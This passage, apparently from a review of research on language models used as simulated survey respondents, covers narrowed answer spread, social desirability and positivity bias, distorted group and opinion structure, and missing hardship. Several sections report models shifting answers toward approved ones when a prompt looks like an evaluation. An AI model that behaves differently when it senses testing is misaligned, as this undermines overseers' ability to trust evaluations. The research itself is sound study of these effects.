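−[a × log p + (1 − a) × log(1 − p)]

which is lowest when p equals a. If the examples show 70 people choosing A and 30 choosing B, the model learns a 70–30 split. If they contain only one reply, a is 1, and the model learns to choose A every time. In the experiments by Dierking and colleagues, where every example favoured the same side, models chose that side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the data.

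Centaur's results fit this explanation. Its developers trained Llama 3.1 70B on many people's choices in psychology experiments, so its training data included different answers to similar questions. Centaur scored 8.5 on SimBench, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the ordinary tuned version. Unlike the ordinary tuned version, it did better on questions where people disagreed than on those where they agreed.

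Preference tuning increased the error of OLMo-2 7B by about as much as instruction tuning had. It slightly reduced the error of Tulu 3 70B, but the uncertainty ranges for the two tuning stages overlap widely.

Model size may explain part of the conflict. On SimBench, OLMo-2 7B got worse at every stage, but the 13B and 32B versions fell after instruction tuning and rose again after DPO. The training recipe also seems to matter. Liu found that an 8B version of Tulu 3 gave ten similar answers on only 0.5% of questions, compared with 4.0% for the Mistral series. The studies also used different measures. Jang and colleagues tested whether a model varies its answer to one fixed prompt, while Ziaei tested whether the answer changes from one persona to the next. Preference tuning could reduce variation within a single prompt without reducing variation between personas.

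In all of these series, DPO came after instruction tuning, so none of them shows what preference tuning would do to a base model. Training a base model with DPO alone and testing it with real survey questions would separate the effect of preference tuning from that of instruction tuning.

Reinforcement learning can narrow answers even when its designer wants variety. Ziaei trained Qwen 3.5 9B with a reward meant to teach it the human distribution. The reward for each answer was the share of real people who gave it, divided by the share who gave the most common answer. On the loneliness question, a model that copied the human distribution exactly would average a reward of 0.75, while one that always answered 3, the most common answer, would average 1. Training pushed the model toward the higher-reward strategy, and the dispersion ratio fell from 0.73 to 0.21.

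## How simulated respondents avoid undesirable answers and traits

Simulated answers can lean towards what people approve of even when they vary about as much as real answers. The table repeats the earlier invented question about loneliness, from 1 (never) to 5 (always), and adds a second simulated sample:

| Answer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 10% | 20% | 30% | 25% | 15% | 3.15 |
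| Bunched sample | 2% | 18% | 60% | 18% | 2% | 3.00 |
| Shifted sample | 20% | 30% | 30% | 15% | 5% | 2.55 |

The shifted sample has nearly the human spread, with a dispersion ratio of 0.93, but it makes the population look much less lonely.

### Social desirability bias in people and in models

People often give survey answers they expect others to like and respect. Stanford HAI's *Large Language Models Just Want to Be Liked* lists drug use, sexual behavior and earnings as subjects on which this social desirability bias makes answers inaccurate.

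Unlike a person, a simulated respondent has no true answer to hide or reputation to protect, so social desirability bias in a model means only that it gives the approved answer more often than real people do. Post-training may have made the model less likely to write anything prejudiced or unkind, whichever persona it is playing. The model may also have learned to present the persona favorably when a prompt looks like a test.

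A third possibility is that the model copies the flattering answers people give about themselves in surveys. But copying alone would not make the model's answers differ from a survey's, because the survey already contains those flattering answers.

### The signed desirability gap

*Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling* (Chapala, Mironov and Deng, 2025) measured this gap with ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies survey. Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4.1-mini each answered as 5,441 personas. The researchers drew each persona's eight attributes, including age, race, party and church attendance, separately from the survey's totals.

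Five people then labelled, for each question, the answer that would make someone look good to others. For example, they chose "increase" for a question about whether the government should spend more to help people pay for health insurance. They settled on such an answer for nine questions but found none for a question about the economy.

The signed desirability gap is

D = (S(simulated) − S(human)) / Z

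For answers with no natural order, S is the share of respondents who choose the approved answer, and Z is 1. For answers on a scale, S is the average answer, scored so that higher means more approved, and Z is the difference between the highest and lowest points. A positive D means the simulated sample gives more approved answers than people do. If being less lonely counts as approved, D is 0.15 for the shifted sample above and 0.04 for the bunched one.

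The average gap over the nine questions was 0.22 for Llama 8B, 0.12 for Llama 70B and 0.19 for GPT-4.1-mini.

### Approved answers that are also left-leaning or common

On all nine questions, liberals gave the approved answer more often than conservatives. A model that simply leaned left could therefore produce a positive gap. Chapala and colleagues measured how far apart liberals and conservatives were on each question, and seven of the nine show the problem:

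| Question | Liberals minus conservatives | D, Llama 8B | D, Llama 70B | D, GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gun regulation | 0.58 | −0.33 | +0.09 | +0.05 |
| Health insurance | 0.56 | +0.42 | +0.10 | +0.20 |
| Climate change | 0.49 | −0.08 | −0.11 | +0.09 |
| Gay marriage | 0.47 | +0.29 | −0.17 | +0.15 |
| Racial diversity | 0.44 | +0.35 | +0.32 | +0.43 |
| Drug addiction | 0.18 | +0.30 | +0.31 | +0.30 |
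| Gender roles | 0.05 | +0.24 | +0.05 | −0.05 |

A left-wing lean does not fully explain the gaps, because they are not largest where liberals and conservatives disagree most. Gun regulation is one of the most divisive questions but has small or negative gaps, while drug addiction is much less divisive and has a gap of about 0.30 in every model.

Chapala and colleagues consider drug addiction and gender roles the cleaner tests because politics matters least on those topics. But 79% of liberals and 62% of conservatives gave the approved answer on drug addiction, so it was also the most common answer. A gap of 0.30 means that almost every simulated respondent gave it, which would also happen if the model always picked the most common answer, whether or not it was the approved one.

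The question on gender roles avoids this problem. It asks about families in which the man works and the woman looks after the home, and the approved answer is that this arrangement is worse. Most people said it makes no difference, and even among liberals only 8% chose "worse". Llama 8B chose it far more often, which neither politics nor bunching can easily explain. The other two models were close to the human answers, so on the two cleaner questions only Llama 8B, the smallest model, clearly favored the approved answers.

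### Changing the wording of the questions

Chapala and colleagues tried four ways to reduce the gap. They rewrote the questions to ask what "this respondent" would think, with more neutral wording on some, and also tested the third-person wording by itself. They reversed six questions, for example by asking whether climate change is unrelated to severe weather. They told the model to value logic and evidence. Finally, they used a preamble to ask for sincere answers and promise not to judge them.

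The table shows the average change in the absolute size of the gap, so negative numbers are improvements. The starting gaps were 0.31, 0.18 and 0.20. An asterisk means the 95% interval across questions excludes zero, which suggests the effect would extend to other questions.

| Change | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Third person only | −0.064* | +0.029 | −0.043* |
| Third person and neutral wording | −0.065* | +0.043 | −0.050 |
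| Reversed questions | +0.012 | +0.157 | +0.114 |
| Instruction to be logical | −0.051 | −0.018 | +0.042* |
| Request for sincerity | −0.043 | +0.020 | +0.065* |

Third-person wording alone helped most reliably, but it removed only about a fifth of the gap in Llama 8B and GPT-4.1-mini. It did not help Llama 70B, which already chose answers at both extremes too often. Most of the other average effects may be specific to the questions tested.

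Survey researchers use preambles that ask for sincerity to relieve pressure on people, but such a preamble made GPT-4.1-mini's answers worse. Chapala and colleagues suggest that mentioning honesty and judgement may make the prompt seem more like an evaluation, but they did not test this.

Much of the poor result for reversal comes from the gender question. Its reversed version asked about a different subject from the original, couples who share paid work and housework. Without that question, reversal would have narrowed the average gap by 0.07 for Llama 8B and 0.04 for GPT-4.1-mini.

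The gap can shrink even as the sample becomes less representative. On income inequality, the full rewrite narrowed GPT-4.1-mini's gap but moved its overall distribution further from the human one. Chapala and colleagues therefore count a change as reducing the bias only if the model originally favored the approved answer and both measures improve. By this standard, the rewrite reduced the bias on the same four of eight questions in the 2020 and 2024 election surveys. In a separate survey of the Netherlands, Germany and Great Britain, it did so in all three countries on only two of ten questions.

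Third-person wording might help because it makes the prompt less like a test, or because the model no longer gives an opinion of its own that could please or displease the user. It might also turn role-play into a prediction about someone else, which would fit the earlier finding that models describe a group's opinions more accurately than they act them out. The experiment cannot separate these explanations.

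### Personality tests and matched pairs

The idea that models respond to being tested comes from research on personality questionnaires. In *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, Salecha, Ireland and colleagues (2024) varied how many questions a model saw at once. When models saw more questions, their scores moved towards the desirable end of each trait. GPT-4's scores moved by 1.20 human standard deviations, and the bias was stronger in the newer models of the time.

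Longer prompts alone don't explain this. *Social Desirability Bias in Health Screening Questionnaire Responses Generated by OpenAI Models* (O'Malley, 2026) notes that Salecha and colleagues got a similar shift on a single question by stating that it was part of an evaluation. Reversing the questions removed about half of the bias, so a habit of agreeing with statements explains only part of it.

Later models still describe themselves favorably. According to *Effects of personality steering on cooperative behavior in large language model agents*, GPT-5 averaged 4.69 out of 5 for conscientiousness and 2.11 for neuroticism, compared with human averages of 3.55 and 3.04. Its extraversion was close to the human average. But GPT-5 was answering as itself, and an assistant may reasonably describe itself as calm and organized. The same answers would be an error from a persona meant to be anxious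 and disorganized.

Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, did use personas. Nine models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, took a personality test as 50 personas with known profiles. Each persona took it once with instructions to be honest and once with instructions to make the best possible impression. The researchers measured the effect as

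d = average shift towards the desirable end / standard deviation of the shifts

On an ordinary test, where personas rated 60 statements from 1 to 7, scores shifted significantly towards the desirable end for all 45 combinations of model and trait. A second version arranged the same statements in 30 pairs. The statements in each pair described different traits but were almost equally desirable, and the persona indicated which fitted better and by how much. Personas could no longer look good by agreeing with every desirable statement, and only 4 of the 45 shifts remained significant.

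The pairs usually recovered the personas' intended profiles less accurately, partly because 30 comparisons provide less information than 60 ratings. More importantly, the experiment measures how well a model can fake when told to, but survey researchers worry about bias that appears without that instruction.

The accuracy check would not reveal that bias either, because it uses correlations. If every persona came out one point too agreeable, the correlation with the intended profiles would still be perfect. The pairs are a promising design for personality tests, but Okada and colleagues have not shown that using them makes a simulated population more realistic.

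### Selfish and dishonest characters

In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested how well models play people with bad traits. They used 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four levels of morality. Each model received a character's profile and a scene, and continued the story as that character. Other language models then deducted points for each inconsistency with the profile.

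Scores averaged 3.21 for moral paragons such as Jean Valjean and 3.14 for flawed but good characters. They fell to 2.71 for egoists, who put their own interests first without necessarily meaning harm, and to 2.62 for villains such as Joffrey Baratheon. Most of the decline was between flawed but good characters and egoists, with only a small further drop for villains. Letting the models reason before answering did not help.

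Among villains, the models lost the most points on characters labelled hypocritical, deceitful or selfish. They wrote open hostility more easily than deceit. In one scene, two schemers should have probed each other for weaknesses, but Claude Opus 4.1 had them shout insults and threats.

The results for individual traits are less convincing than those for the four levels. Characters labelled "loyal" had larger deductions than those labelled "cruel", even when the loyal characters were mostly good. Each deduction also applies to a whole character, who may be cruel, vain and ambitious at once, so it does not show which trait the model failed to portray.

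The poor scores for egoists matter more for surveys than the scores for villains, because many ordinary people are somewhat selfish and few are villains. The fictional profiles stated each character's faults, but a typical survey persona has only demographic facts, so the model has to infer how many people would keep money they found or lie to an employer. A model that cannot sustain a selfish character when told to seems unlikely to give selfish answers at the right rate without being told, and SimBench's poor results on Machiavellianism also suggest this. However, Yi and colleagues measured how well models played characters, not how common selfish answers are in a sample.

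### Liking too much music

Simulated respondents also give favorable answers on subjects with little moral or political weight. *Tastes without distinction* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) simulated 9,249 people from a 2012 US survey on the arts. It gave GPT-4.1, DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each person's age, sex, race, education, income and type of area, and asked which of 17 kinds of music that person liked. Repeated runs produced 554,940 simulated respondents.

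| Share who like it | Real people | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gospel and other religious music | 26% | 86% | 89% | 76% |
| Folk | 19% | 82% | 61% | 45% |
| Classic rock | 51% | 96% | 95% | 99% |
| Hip-hop | 19% | 18% | 19% | 24% |
| Opera | 10% | 5% | 11% | 5% |
| Reggae | 16% | 7% | 14% | 11% |
| Average of all 17 | 24% | 46% | 46% | 40% |

Real people liked about four of the 17 genres, while simulated people liked seven or eight. Bunching around the most common answer could explain the result for classic rock, which a slight majority of real people like, but it cannot explain the result for gospel. Most real people did not say they liked gospel, so if the models had given every persona the most common answer, no simulated person would have liked it.

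The study is better evidence of a general positivity bias than of social desirability bias, because the models did not greatly exaggerate the popularity of opera, which has prestige. A simple tendency to answer yes doesn't explain the results either, since all three models underestimated the popularity of reggae, Latin music and music from Asia, Africa and the Middle East. The study also shows that a company testing a new product could overestimate demand even when customers have no reason to be embarrassed by their answers.

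### Depression, anxiety and drinking

Simulated people report too many symptoms on depression questionnaires, even though social desirability bias should make them hide their troubles. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3 and GLM-4.7 complete a standard depression questionnaire as personas of different races, genders, incomes and relationship statuses. The questionnaire scores each of eight symptoms from 0 to 3, so totals range from 0 to 24.

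The simulated average was 2.8 to 5.5 points too high in every group that Keough could compare with a national health survey. About 18% of simulated adults reached the usual threshold for depression, compared with 7.5% of real adults. Low-income personas were furthest from the real figures, partly because the prompt also said they were on Medicaid, the public health insurance for poor people. Real poor adults on Medicaid have more symptoms than poor adults in general.

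Severe depression was nevertheless missing. About 0.6% of real adults score 20 or more, so 14,400 people would normally include about 85 of them. None of the 14,400 simulated responses in the comparison did. (These exclude transgender personas, for whom there was no national benchmark.)

The models avoided both ends of the scale, giving the lowest answer to 34% of the questions and the highest to 1%, compared with 75% and 4% for real people. Since most people have few symptoms, avoiding the lowest answer raised the average, while avoiding the highest removed the most severe cases. A service that used this sample to plan its staffing would expect too many mild cases and no emergencies.

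The prompts were requests for a psychiatric assessment, and people who seek one have more symptoms than the general public. Keough estimates that this difference could account for about half of the excess.

O'Malley found signs that simulated respondents both report too much distress and lean towards socially desirable answers. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, o1 and o1-mini answered questionnaires about depression, anxiety, drinking and lifestyle as "a random member of the public". They received the questions either one at a time or all together, and the second format made the questionnaire recognizable. In 14 of the 16 combinations of model and questionnaire, presenting the questions together moved the scores significantly towards the healthier end. GPT-4o mini's depression score fell from 17.5 to 5.6 out of 27, and o1's fell from 13.5 to 11.2. Even 5.6 is well above the general-population average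 of about 3.

Part of the fall may have occurred because the models gave middling answers when they had little context, rather than because they sought approval. The depression questionnaire has nine questions scored from 0 to 3, so answers averaging the middle of the scale would total 13.5, which was also GPT-4o's average when it saw the questions separately. The drinking scores do not fit this explanation, because the two GPT-4o models started close to the human average and the two o1 models started far above it. GPT-4o mini also reported more drinking when it saw the whole questionnaire.

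These results are only a partial guide to how simulated respondents report debt, loneliness or conflict at home. The wording of a depression questionnaire implies that the person may be unwell, and its scale includes several mild answers, whereas a question about whether someone missed a rent payment last year allows only yes or no. A hardship can be completely absent from checklist answers, as emergency room visits were in some of Doudkin's panels. The same model might therefore exaggerate a hardship on a scale and omit it on a checklist. A researcher could test this by asking the same personas about debt in both formats and comparing each set of answers with those of real people who saw the same version.

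## What the skew does to survey results

People commission surveys to learn what percentage of the public approves of something, how that percentage differs between groups, and sometimes how one opinion relates to another. A simulated survey can get the national percentage nearly right and still be badly wrong about the differences between groups and the relations between opinions.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

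Verasight, a company that sells surveys of real people, has published a series of tests of simulated respondents. In the first, *Your Polls On ChatGPT* (Morris, 2025), GPT-4o-mini answered as each of 1,500 American adults, based on their age, sex, race, education, income, location and politics. Donald Trump's approval rating was 39% in the simulated sample and 42% in the real one.

A newer subject went much worse. The question was whether to limit local zoning rules so that builders could put up more homes:

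| Answer | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Limit the rules | 28% | 59% |
| Keep the rules | 43% | 41% |
| Don't know | 29% | 0% |

Leaving out the undecided doesn't fix this, because only 39% of real people with an opinion wanted to limit the rules. A city council that relied on the simulation would see a clear majority for a change that fewer than three in ten real people supported.

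Verasight then tried to improve the method. Morris, Leff and Enns (2025), in *The Limits of Synthetic Samples in Survey Research*, added voting records, each person's opinion of tariffs and step-by-step reasoning, and tried GPT-5. Morris and Leff (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Replicate Survey Data Across Topics?*, went beyond politics, putting 52 single-answer questions to 2,000 people. Morris, Leff and Enns (2026), in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, built the strongest simulation they could. They took 1,000 personas from census records, predicted their politics from 15,000 interviews, and had GPT-5.4 estimate how likely each persona was to give each answer.

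The next table shows the average error per answer option, in percentage points:

| Report | Model | An easier subject | A harder subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | GPT-4o-mini | Trump's approval: 4 | Zoning: 21 |
| September 2025 | GPT-4o and GPT-5 | Vote for Congress: about 1 | Immigration: 11 |
| January 2026 | GPT-5.2 | Politics: 12 | Health care: 23 |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 | Vote for Congress: 2 | Awareness of a US strike in Venezuela: 13 |

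The models did best on questions where party loyalty nearly determines the answer. According to the June 2026 report, party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in Trump's approval and in voting intentions for Congress. Pollsters have also published thousands of results on Trump's approval, which the models may have learned. The simulations are therefore most accurate on questions whose answers are already widely available.

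Political subjects are not always easy to simulate accurately, as the 12-point error in January shows. Accuracy in that test also varied widely between questions, with an average error of 2.5 points on whether it is acceptable to restrict Black Lives Matter protests but 30 points on people's own experiences of inadequate medical care. Morris and Leff give the size of the second error but not its direction, so we cannot tell whether the simulated patients were too satisfied.

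Morris and Leff left checklist questions out of these averages because the simulated respondents did so badly on them. These respondents never ticked 24 of the 77 options, including one that 40% of real people chose. Doudkin's panels had the same problem.

More information about each person did not reliably improve predictions. In the September 2025 report, Morris and colleagues found that the setup that best predicted votes for Congress was the worst at predicting Trump's approval. Tuning a simulation on a known election result may therefore make it less accurate on other questions.

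Increasing the number of personas from 500 to 5,000 in the June 2026 test reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. A pollster would report a margin of error of about 1.4 points for 5,000 randomly chosen real people. Reporting that margin for a simulated result would make an error of seven points look almost impossible.

Verasight has a commercial reason to find fault with simulated respondents, but it publishes its prompts and reports the questions on which simulation did well. Ratto found similar weaknesses using other surveys.

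### Errors within groups

National percentages can hide large errors about small groups. If a group is 5% of the population and its figure is wrong by 30 points, the national figure changes by only 1.5 points. Errors in opposite directions also cancel out. In the June 2026 test, Morris and colleagues found an average error of 6.6 points for the whole population, but 10.4 for independents, 11.7 for Republicans and 13.8 for Democrats.

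In the first Verasight test, 85% of simulated Black respondents disapproved of Trump, compared with 70% of real ones. The simulation halved the share who did not disapprove, from 30% to 15%.

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025) warn of this kind of error in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* cites their work as showing that models can stereotype groups and flatten their answers. Stereotyping gives a group the wrong typical opinion, and flattening removes disagreement among its members. The figures for Black respondents show signs of both, since the simulation overstated the majority view and left out half of the people who did not share it.

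In the June 2026 simulation, Democrats were not left-wing enough and Republicans were not right-wing enough. By contrast, Smith and colleagues at Pew found exaggerated differences between groups.

The way Verasight built its personas may explain this. It predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate statistical models, each using only a person's demographics and location. If a demographic group divides evenly between the parties, and a program draws party and past vote independently, half of the group's Democrats will have voted for Trump. GPT-5.4 would then be right to give these "Democrats" mixed opinions. The Korean personas with too few young conscripts had the same fault.

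Adding a persona may not improve accuracy at all, as Taday Morocho and colleagues found with the World Values Survey. The table shows how often their two models gave a real American's exact answer, with and without eight facts about that person:

| Group | Llama-2-13B, no persona | Llama-2-13B, persona | Qwen3-4B, no persona | Qwen3-4B, persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 37.0% | 36.6% | 39.1% | 39.8% |
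| Low income | 34.7% | 36.6% | 36.9% | 38.5% |
| Unemployed | 34.7% | 36.5% | 36.9% | 39.2% |
| Never had a job | 39.2% | 30.6% | 38.1% | 35.6% |

Random guessing would be right 27.3% of the time. Without a persona, the model received the same prompt for every respondent. Even so, adding the eight facts did not significantly change overall accuracy.

The evidence that personas harm disadvantaged groups is weaker. Accuracy rose slightly for people who were poor or unemployed. The only statistically significant fall in exact matches was with Llama, among just 13 people who had never had a job. Both models are small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer models may make better use of a persona.

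### Opinions that fit together too neatly

Even if the percentage holding each opinion is right, simulated people may hold the wrong combinations of opinions. *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems* (Barrie and Cerina, 2026) compared 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions.

One study compared simulated and real survey answers using principal component analysis, which finds the single scale that explains the most variation in the answers. In a political survey, that scale might run from left to right. The more variation it explains, the easier it is to predict a person's other opinions from one of them. The scale explained substantially more of the variation among simulated people than among real ones. The models also missed many of the smaller patterns in how people differ, such as opinions that do not fit the main scale.

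An invented example with 100 voters shows why this matters:

| Opinions | Real voters | Simulated voters |
|---|---|---|
| Raise taxes on the rich and admit more immigrants | 30 | 45 |
| Raise taxes on the rich only | 20 | 5 |
| Admit more immigrants only | 20 | 5 |
| Neither | 30 | 45 |

Exactly half the voters in each sample support each policy, so comparing the percentages would not reveal a problem. But the correlation between the two opinions is 0.2 among the real voters and 0.8 among the simulated ones. With two questions like these, the main scale explains (1 + r)/2 of the variation, where r is the correlation, which comes to 60% for the real voters and 90% for the simulated ones.

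Suppose a new party wants to raise taxes on the rich without admitting more immigrants. Its programme matches the opinions of 20 real voters but only 5 simulated ones, so a strategist using the simulation would conclude that almost nobody wants such a party.

The simulation would also mislead someone studying causes. Among real voters, 60% of those who want higher taxes on the rich also want more immigration, compared with 40% of the others, a gap of 20 points. Among simulated voters, the figures are 90% and 10%, a gap of 80 points. Neither gap proves that one opinion causes the other, but a researcher who saw the simulated one could conclude that changing people's minds about taxes would greatly change their views on immigration.

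Researchers often compare people with similar backgrounds to rule out other explanations, but this can introduce another error in simulated data. Barrie and Cerina found that controlling for the personas' traits weakened the relations between opinions far more in models than in people. Similarly, *Answering the persona, not the person* compares simulated answers to "the output of a consistent rule applied to a few key cues".

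If party alone determined both answers in the example, the correlation would disappear when a researcher compared only simulated voters of the same party. Real members of one party might still differ because of their jobs, friends or experiences. The researcher would wrongly conclude that party explains the whole correlation.

Argyle and colleagues got a better result with GPT-3, but their prompts included a real person's other survey answers, and those answers supplied much of the structure.

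### Predictions registered before the real survey

*Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, a Johns Hopkins study, used GPT-4.1 to predict the results of a survey of Baltimore City and Baltimore County. The study registered the predictions in July 2026, before anyone had collected the human answers, so the model could not have memorised the results.

The researchers built 1,271 personas from people who had taken the 2025 survey. Each persona included one person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions. The main test covered 22 questions, 21 that were not in the 2025 questionnaire and one that the researchers treated as new. Then 1,161 residents took the 2026 survey.

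To test whether simulated respondents could help choose survey questions, the researchers ranked the questions by the average simulated answer and by how much the simulated answers varied, then compared each ranking with the corresponding ranking from human answers. A rank correlation of 1 means the two rankings have the same order, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| What the ranking compares | Rank correlation |
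|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.31 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 |
| Difference between Black and white residents | 0.68 |
| Difference between full-time workers and unemployed people | 0.57 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.08 |

The ranking by variance was not statistically significant. The result for ideology was poor partly because conservatives and liberals barely differed on the questions. Rankings from two random halves of the human respondents had a correlation of only 0.35.

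The averages were good enough to help choose questions, but the full distributions were not close. The simulated and human answers differed significantly on 20 of the 22 questions. With about 1,200 respondents in each sample, a gap of roughly six percentage points in the share answering at or below some point on the scale is enough to be significant. Some gaps were much larger. For example, 85% of simulated residents said they walked a few times a week, compared with 16% of real ones.

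On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated answers had an average variance of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for the human answers. That corresponds to a dispersion ratio of about 0.77.

The model predicted the direction of group differences better than their size. In the published figures, the average gap between full-time workers and unemployed people was 0.72 standard deviations in the simulation and 0.32 in the real survey. Part of the excess arises because the simulated answers varied less, which makes any gap look larger when it is measured in standard deviations. The 2026 survey also included only 51 unemployed people, so the real gaps are uncertain. Even so, a service that used the simulation would probably overestimate how much unemployed people differ from workers.

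### Does hardship disappear from the results?

The Baltimore study includes an apparent counterexample to the claim that simulated surveys leave out hardship. The simulated and human distributions matched on all six further questions about transport problems, such as having to skip a trip or being unable to leave the house.

However, the same six questions were in the 2025 survey, so each persona's prompt already contained a real person's answers to them. The model repeated every valid earlier answer exactly instead of predicting a new one, and the human averages hardly changed between the two years.

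Copying old survey answers gives wrong results when circumstances change. One of the 22 main questions, whether people had opened a window in the past 24 hours, was also in the 2025 survey. The simulated respondents again copied the old answers, so 64% said yes, compared with 37.5% of people in 2026. Copying can also exaggerate hardship. The share of people who could not rely on their vehicle fell from 21% in 2025 to 8% in 2026, so a simulation that repeated the 2025 answers would have reported more than twice the actual share.

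The six transport questions show that a model can preserve hardship in its answers when the prompt includes a real person's report of it.

Four of the main questions provide a better test, because the personas had not answered them in 2025. The averages run from 0 to 1, and a higher number means more trouble, worry or fear:

| Question | Simulated average | Real average |
|---|---|---|
| Trouble getting to medical appointments | 0.14 | 0.09 |
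| Worry about affording to stay | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Difficulty of finding an equivalent home | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| Fear of deportation | 0.02 | 0.16 |

The simulation overstated three of these hardships and nearly eliminated the fourth. The question about transport to medical appointments is a fairer counterexample than the six copied questions, because it was one of only two main questions where the full simulated and human distributions did not differ significantly. Its simulated answers were also slightly more varied than the human ones.

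Out-of-date information may explain some of the excess worry. Residents' worries about paying for housing fell between 2025 and 2026, but the personas still had the earlier answers. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so its training data could not have included later events that may have made people more afraid of deportation.

Simulated surveys therefore do not always remove hardship. When the prompt included a real person's earlier answers, GPT-4.1 inferred plenty of everyday difficulty, much as models' answers to depression questionnaires included too many mild symptoms. Hardship is more likely to disappear when the model invents the life story, when the question has tick-box answers, or when the prompt contains little evidence of hardship.

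### Who is harmed when simulations replace people

A wrong percentage does harm when someone acts on it. The studies above tested answers but not the decisions based on them, though they show which people a decision-maker would be most likely to misjudge.

In *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025), simulated copies of real people were more accurate for those with more education, higher incomes and moderate political views. The copies gave the right answer 75% of the time, but so did generic personas based only on demographics. Ratto's results showed a similar pattern for education and income. Public services often most need to hear from people with little education and low incomes.

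The Baltimore results suggest how the skew could affect policy. A clinic that relied on the simulation would find almost no fear of deportation among residents, and might see no need to reassure patients that it is safe to come in. The simulation also predicted that only 4% of residents knew nothing about a neighbourhood called Homeland, compared with 56% in reality. A housing programme that relied on this figure might offer people help with moving there without telling them what the area is like.

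Companies already use simulated people for health decisions, as in CVS Health's work with Simile on patients' medicines. If simulated patients rarely struggle to pay, a company might send reminders to people who skip their pills because they cannot afford them. Verasight's tests found the largest errors on health care, which is a reason to check such results against real patients. But Verasight did not test Simile's system, so its figures are not evidence that CVS Health made this mistake.

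Product designers could also overlook what customers want. Given a checklist of features, simulated respondents like those in Verasight's January 2026 test could all leave out one that 40% of customers would say they need. The company might then drop that feature before customers had a chance to object.

More detailed personas may not protect the groups most at risk. Harry and Feng prove, under two assumptions, that a simulation with fixed personas cannot reproduce the part of a population's behaviour that is specific to that population and its circumstances. They conclude that the greatest risk is to groups whose behaviour depends most on context. For example, someone might speak freely about money to a friend but hide debts from an official who could stop their benefits. A persona that answers both the same way would mislead the benefits office, even if its biography included every debt.

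Pew Research Center expects that AI may become better at imitating respondents, but it objects on principle to replacing them because it believes polling is about asking real people what they think. A real tenant can report a problem that the survey's designers hadn't considered, while a simulated tenant can report it only if the model or the prompt already contains some trace of it.

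## What corrections recover

Corrections recover the most when they add information from real people to the personas or the results. Easier corrections each address one fault and add no evidence about who is ill, in debt or lonely. Demographic reweighting corrects the mix of people, and third-person wording slightly reduces the tendency to give socially approved answers. Using stated percentages, mixing in a second model or applying Soft Preference Learning can restore some variety.

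### Personas built from people's records

*Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* compares personas built from different kinds of records. Claude 3.7 Sonnet read one person's film reviews, online purchases or survey answers, wrote a description of that person and predicted 11 demographic facts. The researchers chose 30 such personas for each demographic group, such as Democrats or people aged 30 to 49. For each persona, the model estimated how likely each answer was, and the researchers averaged these estimates. As a baseline, they gave the model a single fact about the group, such as "You are Male".

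The total variation distances from the General Social Survey were:

| What the model received | Distance |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the group | 0.169 |
| One demographic fact | 0.151 |
| Personas that the model invented | 0.160 |
| Personas from film reviews | 0.169 |
| Personas from purchases | 0.163 |
| Personas from a different survey | 0.167 |
| The same, sorted into groups by people's true demographics | 0.154 |

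Film reviews were no better than knowing nothing about the group. Across the five surveys, personas from outside records seldom beat the single fact. One reason is that Claude often guessed the demographics wrong, so a persona based on a woman could end up representing men. Sorting the personas by people's true demographics reduced the distance in all 12 comparisons, but often not enough to beat the single fact.

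Personas worked best when they came from the same people's answers to other questions in the same survey. The researchers wrote personas from true demographics and the answers to 80% of the General Social Survey's questions, then tested them on the rest. Across three splits of the questions, the distances were 0.111, 0.139 and 0.153, compared with 0.131, 0.147 and 0.169 for the single fact. The advantage was largest for small groups.

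That is an improvement of 5 to 15%, and the method requires people who have already answered most of a long survey. It could therefore help a pollster predict how an existing panel would answer a new question, but it could not replace the panel. Because each persona stated percentages, the test also doesn't show whether the personas would give varied answers in an interview.

### Hardship in the retirement-savings study

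*From Demographics to Survey Anchors* shows which hardships reappear in simulated answers when the prompt includes a person's real survey answers. It uses data from 5,461 participants in France, Germany and Spain, drawn from a European survey of people over 50. Qwen3 14B answered as each person twice, first from seven demographic facts and then from about 175 of that person's survey answers. The prompt never included the answer the model had to predict.

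| Question | Distance, demographics only | Distance, with survey answers |
|---|---|---|
| Own health | 0.514 | 0.132 |
| Whether the household can make ends meet | 0.455 | 0.263 |
| Savings after two years of interest | 0.581 | 0.374 |
| Satisfaction with life | 0.248 | 0.251 |
| Sad or depressed in the past month | 0.293 | 0.307 |
| Average of all 15 questions | 0.422 | 0.280 |

The survey answers recovered much of the financial strain but did not bring the overall share of sad people closer to the true figure. The model did identify which individuals were sad more accurately, and its score for matching individual answers rose from 0.50 to 0.61.

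The failure on sadness is surprising because the researchers withheld only the target question, so the prompt could still contain closely related ones. An ordinary statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same question came within 0.08 of the real distribution. The survey therefore contained enough information to approximate that distribution, at least for a method that had seen how often people report sadness.

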